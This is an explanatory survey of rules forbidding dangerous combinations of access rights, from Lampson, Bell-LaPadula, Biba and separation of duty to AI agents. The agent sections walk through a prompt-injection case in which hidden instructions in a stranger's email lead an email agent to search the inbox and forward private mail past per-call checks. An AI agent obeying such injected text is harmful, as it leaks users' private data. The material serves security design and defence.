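# Forbidding dangerous combinations of access rights, from classical computer security to AI agents

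## Access rights, AI agents and what a forbidden combination is

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which users and programs may do what with which data and devices. Most of its rules deal with one right at a time, such as a program's right to read a certain file or a user's right to use a certain printer. However, some rights are harmless alone and dangerous together. For example, a program that can both read private letters and send messages can leak the letters, while a program with only one of these rights cannot.

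Since the 1970s, computer scientists have designed rules against such combinations in military files, company accounts, financial advice and phone apps. The problem arises again with AI agents, language models that operate software on a person's behalf and may hold many access rights at once.

### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

A subject is a user, a program or one run of an AI agent whose access the system checks. An object is what the subject acts on, such as a file, a record, a device or a service. A right, or permission, allows a subject to perform one kind of operation on an object.

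Lampson's *Protection* (1971) arranged these in a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (Lampson's word was "domain") and a column for each object, and the cell where they meet lists the operations the subject may perform on the object. In Lampson's example, one subject owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other subjects the right to read it. Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. They can keep each row with its subject, as a list of unforgeable tickets called capabilities, or each column with its object, as an access control list.

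Either way, an ordinary check looks up only one cell, so it can't detect a forbidden combination, which is a pattern across several cells of the same row.

Rows also change, so a safe row may later become unsafe. In Lampson's model, the owner of an object can grant rights to it, and other subjects can pass on a right if it carries a mark called the copy flag. *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* (2001) cites a 1976 result that, for access matrices in general, no algorithm can always determine whether a right could leak to a subject that should not have it. One remedy is to restrict how rights may spread so that an algorithm can determine this.

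### The reference monitor

A matrix only describes access rights, so something has to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a component that does this, called the reference monitor. It checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. Anderson proposed it because the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared a malicious user who could write and run programs on it.

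The mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson measured a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635, against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it did work on the program's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it would have between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

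Designers of AI agents have taken up the idea. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every action an agent requests, keeps language models out of the decision and is simple enough to check against Anderson's three criteria. But its policy language evaluates each action separately. A monitor can meet all three criteria and still allow a dangerous combination, because the criteria concern how faithfully it enforces the policy, not what the policy contains. *Agenra* (2026) presents another monitor for agents and states the same limit, that the monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy.

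### Least privilege and separation of privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Two of them closely concern combinations of rights.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact. It also removes many dangerous combinations, since a program that never needs to send messages does not get the right to send them. But if a job needs three rights that are dangerous together, least privilege allows all three. A rule against the combination forbids granting them together, so someone must redesign the job.

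Separation of privilege means that, where feasible, a mechanism should require two keys to unlock it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as familiar examples. If different people or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock the mechanism. This protection is lost if one subject holds both keys, so the principle implies that this combination is forbidden. Separation of duty, which businesses use against fraud, applies the same idea to whole tasks.

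### Agents, tools, sessions and prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, fetch a web page or send an email. The model writes a request for a tool, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step, and the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or another stopping point.

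A model's context window is the text it can read. A session is one run of an agent, from the start of a fresh context window until the harness discards it. In the access matrix, the session is the subject, and permission to call a particular tool is a right. The harness is a natural place for a reference monitor, since every tool call passes through it.

*What is an agent?* divides tools into read tools, which observe the world, and write tools, which change it. This division is too coarse for security. Opening a stranger's email and opening the user's tax return are both reads, but the first may expose the agent to text written by an attacker, while the second gives it private information.

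Untrusted content is anything an attacker may have written. It matters because a model receives it in the same context window as the user's instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that content, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Filters and training reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to their targets defeated twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Designers of rules on combinations of tools assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and try to limit what it can then do.

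### An email agent

*Meta's Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline that allows an unsupervised session to have at most two of three risky properties. It illustrates the danger with an assistant called Email-Bot. Such an agent reads new mail from anyone, searches the user's existing inbox for background, and sends replies, all of which are normal parts of handling email.

Suppose an attacker sends the user a spam message containing instructions to collect private messages and forward them. When the agent opens the message to summarise it, the instructions enter the context window. If the model follows them, it searches the inbox, which adds the results to the window, and then calls the sending tool with the attacker's address and the private text. Each call uses a permitted tool, so a monitor that checks tool permissions one call at a time finds no violation.

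If the agent cannot read mail from strangers, the attacker has no way to reach it. If it cannot read the inbox, it has no private data to collect, unless the session started with private data in its context. If it has no sending tool, it cannot send the text out.

A tool may belong to more than one class. An inbox search, for example, can return both a secret and an old message from a stranger that contains an attack. *Agenra* similarly warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. Anyone who sorts tools into classes therefore has to look at what each one can return.

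### The formal definition

Let H be the set of rights that a subject holds, and let F be a family of forbidden sets of rights. H is permissible if and only if no set in F is a subset of H.

The email agent's three rights are reading strangers' mail (*m*), searching the private inbox (*p*) and sending mail (*s*). The family F has one member, {*m*, *p*, *s*}, so the rule excludes one of the 2³ = 8 subsets of these rights. The table compares this rule with a ban on the pair {*p*, *s*}, the more obvious way to keep the agent from sending out private mail.

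| Rights held | What the agent can do | Ban on {*m*, *p*, *s*} | Ban on {*p*, *s*} |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Discuss text that the user types in | permits | permits |
| *m* | Summarise incoming mail | permits | permits |
| *p* | Find old messages | permits | permits |
| *s* | Send what the user dictates | permits | permits |
| *m*, *p* | Brief the user on new mail, with background | permits | permits |
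| *m*, *s* | Answer strangers without access to past mail | permits | permits |
| *p*, *s* | Write to contacts, drawing on past mail | permits | refuses |
| *m*, *p*, *s* | Handle all correspondence | refuses | refuses |

The pair ban rules out an agent that uses past correspondence to write to colleagues and never opens a stranger's message. Banning {*m*, *p*} or {*m*, *s*} instead would also exclude one useful set besides the triple, and banning all three pairs would leave only the empty set and the single rights. In general, with *n* rights, forbidding one set of *k* rights excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible holdings. An agent platform with ten tools has 1,024 possible holdings. A forbidden triple excludes 128, a forbidden pair 256 and a ban on one tool 512.

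That is an argument for forbidding the largest set that still stops the harm, so the choice of set depends on the harm. Forbidding the triple is the right choice against an attacker who wants the user's private mail. It does not stop an attacker who wants the agent to send phishing messages in the user's name, because reading strangers' mail and sending may be enough for that. A designer who also wants to prevent phishing must add {*m*, *s*} to F. The triple then becomes redundant, since every holding that contains it also contains the pair.

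Spera (2026) proves two properties of rules with this form in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Removing rights from a safe set always leaves a safe set, so a list of the smallest unsafe sets describes the whole boundary between safe and unsafe sets. Joining two safe sets, however, can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs only two harmless elements that together yield a forbidden result. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this effect for decades; the paper focuses on people who approve the parts of an AI system separately and then connect them. For example, a session with {*m*, *p*} and another with {*s*} each pass the test, but if the first can send text to the second, together they can do everything the forbidden triple allows.

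Spera's model also covers rights that produce further rights. Before the test, one adds to H everything its members make possible, repeating until nothing new appears. A tool that runs arbitrary code on a machine with an internet connection should count as a sending tool, whatever it is called.

### When the test applies

A system can apply the test when it grants rights, when a subject has them active together, or after the subject has used some of them.

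The simplest option is to test when rights are granted. H is then every right the subject holds, and an administrator might set up the email agent without the sending tool. The monitor needs no record of earlier events, but the agent can never send anything, even in a session with no message from a stranger.

A looser rule lets a subject hold every right in a forbidden combination but activate only some of them at a time. For example, a clerk may have the rights to order goods and to approve payments, but use only one of them in each login. This is not enough for an AI agent, because turning off its mail-reading tool leaves the mail in the context window, and an injected instruction in that mail can still affect the agent once the sending tool is turned on. Limiting which tools are active therefore separates the rights only if the harness also discards the context at each change.

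The third possibility is to keep a record of the rights that the subject has already used. Call this set U. A request to use right *r* passes if and only if no member of F is a subset of U ∪ {*r*}. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives what is probably the smallest example of a rule that depends on history, which forbids sending after a file read. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may send freely, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, the monitor stops the program if it tries to send.

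The protection such a lock gives depends on when it closes. Dongol analysed agents whose sequence of steps is fixed before they read anything untrusted, and compared three positions for a lock that withdraws the sending tool. If the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret before the lock closes, an injected instruction can make it send the secret. Closing the lock between the two reads protects that secret, but not private data that the agent had in memory from the start. Only a lock that closes before the untrusted read is secure however the model behaves, and Dongol's computer-checked proof of this assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. The rule with U has the same gap as a lock that closes between the reads. It lets a session send after reading a stranger's mail, which is safe only if the session began with nothing private in its context.

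Dongol also acknowledges that an agent whose task is to answer mail cannot do its job without the sending tool, although an agent that only summarises mail loses nothing.

### What a subject holds and where data goes

All of these tests concern what a subject holds or has used. Another approach is to restrict where data can flow. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes "permission laundering", in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing each tool's permission check. A limit on flow would extend the document's restriction to the summary, while leaving the agent free to send other things.

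A limit on holdings is cruder than a rule on flow because it blocks the email agent from sending even a harmless "thank you". But it works without anyone having to know which words in a reply came from which source, which is hard to determine with a language model because everything in the context window can influence the output. Forbidding the triple doesn't prevent every unwanted flow, since an agent with only {*p*, *s*} may still send private text to the wrong colleague by mistake.

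A monitor that observes only a single run also has a theoretical limit. Schneider showed that it cannot enforce exactly the policy that no information flows from one place to another. Suppose the email agent answers a meeting request with "no". Whether the reply reveals anything about the user's calendar depends on what the agent would have answered if the calendar had been different, and the monitor never observes that other run. It can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees there is no flow, but that rule also stops some runs that would have revealed nothing.

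Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of putting "strings on information", so that a tax adviser, for example, may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems attempted this in 1975. ADEPT, from the System Development Corporation, did so by tracking the secrecy classification of everything that went into a file and marking the output with the highest level found.

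## Secrecy levels and rules on reading and writing, from the 1970s

ADEPT kept classified files apart in the late 1960s, but Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, found neither it nor any other existing system satisfactory. The two worked at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor of the US Air Force, and wanted a mathematical guarantee of security for computers shared by people with different clearances. The Bell-LaPadula model, which they developed over several volumes, stops a subject from reading data above its clearance. It also forbids the combination of reading secret data and writing to a less secret place at the same time.

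### Levels, categories and dominance

Every subject and object in the model has a label with two parts. The first is a level, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, in rising order. The second is a set of categories, which are projects or topics that a person needs to know about for their work. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

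(ℓ₁, K₁) ≥ (ℓ₂, K₂) if and only if ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

Sometimes neither of two labels dominates the other. For example, a user with clearance (secret, {air}) may not read a file labelled (secret, {navy}), and a user with clearance (secret, {navy}) may not read a file labelled (secret, {air}).

Each subject S has a clearance C(S), and each object O has a label L(O). The simple security property, or "no reading up", lets S read O only if C(S) ≥ L(O). Both this rule and the access matrix must permit the read, so a file's owner can't waive the label by granting a right.

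Bell and LaPadula called a computer's state secure if every access in progress satisfies this condition. Their Basic Security Theorem shows that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state, never changes a label and adds only accesses that satisfy the condition. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

The 1973 report ended with a problem that the theorem did not solve. A subject with permission to append text to a file could add something more secret than the file's label indicates. The label would then be wrong, and a reader who lacks the necessary clearance could open the file without breaking the rule.

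### The *-property

The second volume closed the gap with the *-property (pronounced "star property"), or "no writing down". If a subject has one object open for reading and another open for alteration, the label of the second must dominate the label of the first. Bell (1974) explained why in the third volume of *Secure Computer Systems*. A subject with both objects open might copy information from the more secret one into the less secret one. The less secret object's recorded label would then be false, and the system could no longer control who learns the secret. The system must therefore prevent the two accesses from occurring together.

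In the terms of the formal definition above, F contains every pair {read O₁, alter O₂} for which L(O₂) does not dominate L(O₁). Checking each new access against every open file is laborious, so Bell gave each subject a current level, c(S), which its clearance must dominate. Three comparisons then replace the pairwise checks:

- S may read O only if c(S) ≥ L(O).
- S may append to O, without seeing its contents, only if L(O) ≥ c(S).
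- S may both read and alter O only if L(O) = c(S).

Every file open for reading is then at or below c(S), and every file open for alteration is at or above it, so no forbidden pair can occur.

An office with two levels, unclassified and secret, and two categories, air and navy, has 2 × 2² = 8 possible labels. An analyst with clearance (secret, {air}) can log in at any current level that this clearance dominates. The table shows what the labels allow in two such logins.

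| Label of the file | Login at (unclassified, ∅) | Login at (secret, {air}) |
|---|---|---|
| (unclassified, ∅) | read and alter | read |
| (unclassified, {air}) | append | read |
| (unclassified, {navy}) | append | nothing |
| (unclassified, {air, navy}) | append | nothing |
| (secret, ∅) | append | read |
| (secret, {air}) | append | read and alter |
| (secret, {navy}) | append | nothing |
| (secret, {air, navy}) | append | append |

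The analyst can write on the unclassified notice board in the first login and read secret air files in the second. No single current level allows both, because it would have to dominate (secret, {air}) to read the files and lie at or below (unclassified, ∅) to write on the board.

If the office keeps one file under each label, there are 64 ways to choose a file to read and a file to alter, including the same file twice. Dominance allows 27 of these and forbids 37. The administrator doesn't have to write out the 37 forbidden pairs, because they follow from the eight labels.

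### The Trojan horse

The restriction applies even to people cleared to know the secrets, because the programs they run may not deserve the same trust. It cannot stop a cleared person from memorising a document and repeating it.

Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains the threat with the Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that its user would not have chosen. Suppose someone without clearance writes a useful text editor, and an analyst with clearance opens a secret file with it. The editor runs with the analyst's rights, so it can read the file, and it quietly copies the text to an unclassified file that the editor's author later reads. Nobody has read above their clearance, so the simple security property doesn't stop the leak.

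The *-property stops the copy without anyone having to detect the hidden function. It also stops an editor with no hidden function from saving a harmless note to the same place.

### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, replaced the military levels with any set of security classes and a relation between them, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The relation has to be transitive, because if a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, forbidding it to copy *a* straight into *c* makes no sense.

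Denning's other ingredient is an operator, ⊕, that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. It is the lowest class that both inputs may flow into. With the labels above,

(secret, {air}) ⊕ (unclassified, {navy}) = (secret, {air, navy}).

A finite set of classes with such an operator and a lowest class forms a lattice. In Denning's non-military example, which uses records on individuals, a mixture of medical and financial data may flow only to places labeled for both. Because the flow relation → is transitive, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, so a checker can check each operation separately.

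Finding every flow is harder. Denning's example is the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0". If *b* starts at 1, its final value reveals whether *a* was 0, even if the assignment never ran and nothing was copied from *a* to *b*. Denning called this an implicit flow, and a tool that follows only copied values misses it.

A rule on the whole process covers this case. If process *p* may read *a* only when *a* → *p* and write *b* only when *p* → *b*, then *a* → *b* holds whenever *p* does both, whatever happens inside the process. This is the trade-off described earlier between limits on holdings and rules on flow.

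### The high-water mark

Labels can be fixed, or they can change with what a subject or file has taken in. ADEPT's automatic file marking, mentioned earlier, used labels that change. Weissman described it in 1969 in *Security Controls In The ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System*. A subject's high-water mark is the combined label of everything it has read so far. In Denning's notation, a subject with mark *h* that reads object O gets the new mark *h* ⊕ L(O).

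Suppose a process starts at (unclassified, ∅), reads a file labelled (secret, {air}) and then reads one labelled (unclassified, {navy}). Its mark becomes (secret, {air, navy}), a label neither file has, because anything the process now writes may combine information from both files.

The *-property, by contrast, concerns files that are open at the same time, and whether that is enough to prevent leaks depends on what a process remembers. In *Reasoning About Security Models*, McLean (1987) argued that a process without memory can safely write to a public file as soon as it has closed the secret one, so a rule that still blocks it is too strict. A process with memory, however, can close the secret file, lower its current level and write what it remembers to a public file. McLean could make sense of the rule only by assuming that a process forgets everything when its level changes.

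An agent session that keeps its context window violates this assumption. A high-water mark works without it, because the mark can't fall while the process runs. Some recent agent systems use secrecy levels this way.

### Biba's mirror image

In the table above, an unclassified login can append to secret files. This leaks nothing, but it lets a user without clearance add false information to them. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed the rules to protect data from corruption.

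Each subject S and object O gets an integrity level, I, which records how far others can rely on it. Under the strict integrity policy, S may read O only if I(O) ≥ I(S), and may alter O only if I(S) ≥ I(O). The rules are "no reading down" and "no writing up". For example, a payroll program may not take input from an anonymous web page, and a program that takes such input may not alter the payroll.

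Biba also offered two looser policies. In the low-water-mark policy, a subject may read unreliable data, but its integrity level then drops to the level of that data. The ring policy lets subjects read anything and limits only what they alter, so programs must handle bad input safely.

The Bell-LaPadula rules prevent the email agent from searching the private inbox and then sending mail to outsiders, the pair {*p*, *s*}. If sending in the user's name requires high integrity, Biba's rules prevent the agent from reading a stranger's mail and then sending, the pair {*m*, *s*}. Either model is therefore stricter than a ban on the triple {*m*, *p*, *s*}.

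### Label creep, trusted subjects and declassification

A mark that can only rise eventually interferes with work. A process that reads one line from a secret navy file puts the navy category on all its later output, and anyone who uses that output inherits the label. Through this process, called label creep, files gradually acquire higher labels than their contents require, and fewer people can read them. With *n* levels and *k* categories, a mark can rise at most *n* − 1 + *k* times before it reaches the top, which is three times in the two-level office. In Denning's lattice, information may flow from every class to the highest one, but not from the highest class to any other.

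With fixed labels, a program at the secret level can receive a message from an unclassified program but can't send back a receipt, because the receipt would be a write down. The analyst can log in again at a lower level to write to an uncleared colleague, but this doesn't help if the message needs information from a secret file.

Bell responded in 1974 by exempting some subjects from the *-property. The rule applies only to a set S′ of subjects that might mix information of different levels. The others are trusted subjects, and Bell allowed the exemption only if someone had demonstrated that the subject would not cause the kind of leak the rule was meant to prevent. Trusted subjects still may not read above their clearance. Bell later attributed the idea to difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure Unix system, where the original rule had proved too simple.

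A typical trusted subject is a program that removes the secret paragraphs from a report and releases the rest under a lower label. Most organisations with secrets need this process, called declassification. But the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover what the program does, so secrecy depends on whether its inspectors understood it correctly. Verifying a decision about which paragraphs are harmless is much harder than verifying a comparison of two labels.

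### Covert channels

The rules cover only operations that the monitor treats as reads or writes, so they do not prevent leaks by other means. For example, the name of a secret file may itself be secret, yet it appears in the directory that lists the file. Bell therefore treated directories as objects with their own labels.

Other leaks don't involve a stored object. For example, a Trojan horse at the secret level can keep the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leave it idle for one second to signal a 0. An unclassified program on the same machine can recover the bits by timing its own calculations. At one bit per second, sending 1,000 eight-bit characters takes about two and a quarter hours. Neither program opens a forbidden file. This is called a covert channel, and Denning explicitly left such effects on system load outside the lattice model.

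Designers can make the channel slower or noisier, for instance by giving each program fixed time slots, but this wastes capacity. Moving secret work to a separate machine closes this channel but also gives up the sharing that the model was supposed to make safe.

### System Z

Supporters of the Bell-LaPadula model took confidence from its Basic Security Theorem. McLean attacked the model's definition of security in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, showing that one could prove the same theorem for obviously insecure models. A property always holds if it holds at the start and every step preserves it. This is as true of a rule that requires everyone to read up as it is of "no reading up". Brewer and Nash later claimed, in 1989, that the model could not express their policy for financial advisers.

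McLean's 1987 paper added a counterexample called System Z, which starts in a secure state and has only one type of action. Whenever a subject requests any access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the access matrix and grants the request. Because all levels are then equal, no subject can read above its level or write below it. Every state therefore satisfies the definition of security, even though any user can get any file.

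Some defenders answered that the model implicitly included tranquility, the principle that labels do not change while the system runs. McLean replied that the 1976 edition didn't mention this principle and contained a rule that broke it. A system that could never change a label would also be too restrictive to use.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, pointed out that the first report had included tranquility. Both were right, since they were citing different volumes. The first theorem of 1973 assumed fixed labels, but a revised theorem in the same report allowed the system to raise clearances and lower the classification of objects. Bell distinguished strong tranquility, where object labels never change, from weak tranquility, where they change only at the explicit request of an authorized subject.

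Bell mainly argued that the model was never meant to capture everything people mean by security. Designers who don't want System Z can add a rule against it, but others may want it. Bell's example was a portable computer for military observers near the front. If the enemy is about to capture it, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels them all as unclassified. This is sensible, and in the model it looks like System Z.

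But the example also supports McLean. Bell acknowledged that the overwriting is not visible in the model. By the model's definition, a computer that erases its secrets before relabelling the files is as secure as one that relabels them with the secrets still inside. The difference lies in the change of labels, so a definition based only on states can't express it. McLean concluded that a secure system needs secure transitions as well as a secure initial state, but admitted that the transition rules in the 1987 paper were still too lax about changing levels. Any list of forbidden combinations also needs a rule on who may edit the list or the labels it depends on.

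### Whether a right can ever leak

Unlike labels, which rarely change, the access matrix changes whenever an owner grants a right. In 1976, *Protection in Operating Systems*, by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, showed the result mentioned earlier, that no algorithm can predict for access matrices in general what access such changes could eventually allow.

In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells of the matrix contain certain rights. If they do, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes subjects and objects. An example is "if S₁ owns O, give S₂ the right to read O". The safety problem is to determine, from the starting matrix and the commands, whether a subject could ever acquire a particular right to an object.

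Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, outlines the proof, which uses a protection system to imitate a Turing machine. This is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. The construction goes roughly as follows:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. A right that this subject holds over itself stands for the symbol on the square.
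2. A right over the next subject records which squares are neighbours, and a further right marks the machine's position and internal state.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. Creating a new subject lengthens the tape.
4. One special right appears in the matrix only if the machine halts.

An algorithm that solved every safety problem could therefore determine whether any given program will halt. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

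The result covers all possible sets of commands, and safety can be easier to determine in narrower systems. *Protection in Operating Systems* itself identified decidable cases, including systems in which each command makes only one change to the matrix. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and repaired an error in the proof of how hard this case is. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, in the same year as *Protection in Operating Systems*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety can be determined in time proportional to its size. If no command can create subjects or objects, the number of possible matrices is finite and a program can in principle search them all, but ten subjects, ten objects and three rights already give 2³⁰⁰ matrices.

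Denning considered the general result mainly of theoretical interest and designed the lattice as a restricted model in which security would be easy to determine.

The same limit applies to forbidden combinations. Suppose F contains only {*a*, *b*}, and a subject permanently holds *a*. It can then obtain the forbidden pair exactly when *b* can leak to it. No procedure can decide for every system whether *b* can leak, so an administrator can't always verify from the starting rights and the commands that the subject will never hold both.

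The administrator can still keep the promise by adding a check to every command. Before each change to the matrix, the monitor computes the rights each affected subject would hold and refuses the change if any subject's rights would include a forbidden set from F. If no subject holds a forbidden set at the start, none ever will, by the same induction as in the Basic Security Theorem. This guarantee covers only the rights recorded in the matrix, and it does not prevent two subjects from pooling their rights. The administrator also cannot always find out in advance whether the monitor will ever have to refuse a change that someone needs for their work, because that is the original safety problem again.

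## Separation of duty and mutually exclusive roles, 1987 to 2007

The Bell-LaPadula model keeps secrets from people without clearance, but most companies worry more about fraud by employees who are allowed to use the accounts. Someone who can both order goods and authorise payment can invent an order and take the money. Long before computers, accountants reduced this risk through separation of duty, giving the steps of a sensitive task to different people so that a thief needs an accomplice.

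In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that commercial systems need rules to keep data correct, and that models based on a lattice of levels cannot supply all of these rules. Researchers held a three-day workshop in response that October. NIST, the US government's standards institute, documented it in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

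### The Clark-Wilson model

The first of Clark and Wilson's two mechanisms is the well-formed transaction, in which users can change important data only through programs that keep it consistent. For example, a payment program debits one account and credits another by the same amount, so the books still balance. Someone must certify each of these programs, called transformation procedures, before anyone uses it.

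Certified programs keep the records consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the world. If a clerk records a delivery that never arrived, the books still balance. A computer usually cannot check the stockroom, so Clark and Wilson added separation of duty as the second mechanism. Different people perform the steps of a transaction, and each can compare the records with what happened.

One of the model's nine rules requires the system to keep a list of triples:

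(user, procedure, {data items}).

The system runs a procedure for a user only if a triple links that user, the procedure and the data it will act on. A triple can let a bookkeeper alter the ledger only through the payment program, whereas a cell in the access matrix might let the bookkeeper alter it without specifying a program. A security officer certifies that the triples separate duties adequately, and nobody who can certify a procedure may run it.

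Simon and Zurko (1997) pointed out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that officers did this difficult work by hand, so they rarely repeated it. The model also didn't record who had certified a procedure, so officers had to remember who wasn't allowed to run it.

### Five rules for one purchase

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, use an example from Clark and Wilson, a purchase with four steps:

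1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
3. Check that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorise the payment.

A company could require a different person for each step of a purchase, but this may be stricter than necessary. Li and colleagues suggest requiring at least three people in total and forbidding anyone from both ordering and paying.

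Simon and Zurko collected the existing versions of separation of duty, added one of their own, and described them in terms of roles, which are job functions that carry rights. Suppose each of the four steps has its own role, and an employee, Alice, wants to help with several.

Under static separation, nobody may belong to both the ordering and the paying role. Simple dynamic separation lets Alice belong to both, but not use them at the same time. Object-based separation lets her belong to every role, but perform only one step on each order. Operational separation lets her hold several roles as long as those roles together don't let her complete the whole task. History-based separation, which Simon and Zurko added, lets her hold all four roles but not perform all four steps on the same order.

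The table shows what Alice could do under each rule if she used a separate login for every step and colleagues did the rest.

| Rule | All four steps, each on a different order | Order and invoice for the same purchase | Order and payment for the same purchase | All four steps of the same purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | refuses | permits | refuses | refuses |
| Simple dynamic | permits | permits | permits | permits |
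| Object-based | permits | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Operational | refuses | permits | permits | refuses |
| History-based | permits | permits | permits | refuses |

Simple dynamic separation doesn't prevent this, because Alice can order, log out, log in again and pay. Li and colleagues therefore argue that it supports least privilege, by limiting what a person can do in one login, but doesn't enforce separation of duty.

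Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in two roles. Static separation can also fail when roles change. Li and colleagues describe an employee who places an order, loses the right to order and then receives the right to authorise payments. The employee never holds both rights at once, but can now authorise payment for the earlier order. To prevent this, the company must either cancel unfinished purchases when it withdraws a right or keep a history of who did what.

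If a company wants only to stop one person from both ordering and paying for the same purchase, it can use the history-based rule and define the sensitive task as those two steps. The rule then permits the first two cases in the table and forbids the last two.

In *On the formal definition of separation-of-duty policies and their composition* (1998), Gligor, Gavrila and Ferraiolo defined many of these rules precisely and worked out how they relate. In *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, Ahn and Sandhu objected that this work left out both limits on a single login and roles that inherit rights from other roles. They also preferred to declare conflicts between permissions rather than between roles, because an administrator could otherwise put two conflicting permissions into one role, by mistake or on purpose.

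### Transaction control expressions

Everyone who handles a paper form signs it, so the form includes its own history. A database usually keeps a record in one place and the log of who changed it in another. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposed attaching the history to the record. A transaction control expression lists the steps in order, with the role that may perform each one. When someone completes a step, their name replaces the role.

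| Step | At the start | After two steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | clerk | Alice | Alice |
| Invoice | clerk | Ben | Ben |
| Goods | storekeeper | storekeeper | Chloe |
| Payment | supervisor | supervisor | Omar |

Alice is a clerk, but she can't record the invoice for her own order because every name in the expression must be different. She can still record invoices for other people's orders. In the terms used earlier, the monitor keeps a separate set U of used rights for each person and each purchase.

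This works for a purchase order, which has a few steps and then goes into an archive, but not for a bank account, which may have hundreds of debits and credits in a company with a few dozen clerks. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) therefore allowed changes to accounts only as a side effect of steps on short-lived records such as payment vouchers. The account keeps a short history of its own, including who opened it, so the system can stop that person from approving payments from it.

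In 1990, Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* used this kind of rule to defend Clark and Wilson's claim about lattice models. Theodore Lee had argued that integrity labels like Biba's, together with partially trusted subjects, were enough for commercial systems. In Nash and Poland's example, purchasing officers normally verify invoices but also enter them when there is a backlog. Officers must not verify invoices they entered themselves. Lee's labels apply to roles, so once they permit officers to do both jobs, they can't stop one officer from doing both on the same invoice.

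Nash and Poland also proposed a simple implementation in which each record has a label with a space for every type of step. Each space contains "not permitted", "not yet executed" or the name of the person who performed the step. Before a new step, the monitor checks that the person has the right to perform it, that the record still allows it and that the person's name isn't in any other space.

The last check is unusual because it requires something to be absent, while a command in the access matrix model of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman can check only that a right is present. Ammann and Sandhu (1992), in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*, found that a later matrix model had to be extended for the same reason. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the standard role-based model can't express object-based separation either, and added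 an execution history to it.

### The role-based standard

By the late 1990s, many companies assigned rights through roles, because moving an employee to a new role is easier than changing dozens of individual permissions. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defined two kinds of constraint, both written as a pair (R, n), where R is a set of roles and n is at least 2.

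- The static constraint is |roles(u) ∩ R| < n for every user u, so nobody may belong to n or more of the roles.
- The dynamic constraint is |active(s) ∩ R| < n for every login s, so nobody may activate n or more of them in one login.

When n = 2, the roles in R are called mutually exclusive. If R contains the four purchasing roles, n = 2 forbids six pairs and allows 5 of the 16 possible holdings, which are no role or any single role. With n = 3 the constraint forbids four triples and allows 11 holdings, and with n = 4 it forbids only the full set and allows 15. The pair (R, n) is a short way to write a family F of forbidden sets.

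Some roles inherit the rights of others, so the constraint must count inherited roles too. If a head of finance has all the rights of a finance clerk, a rule that keeps clerks from placing orders must also apply to the head of finance.

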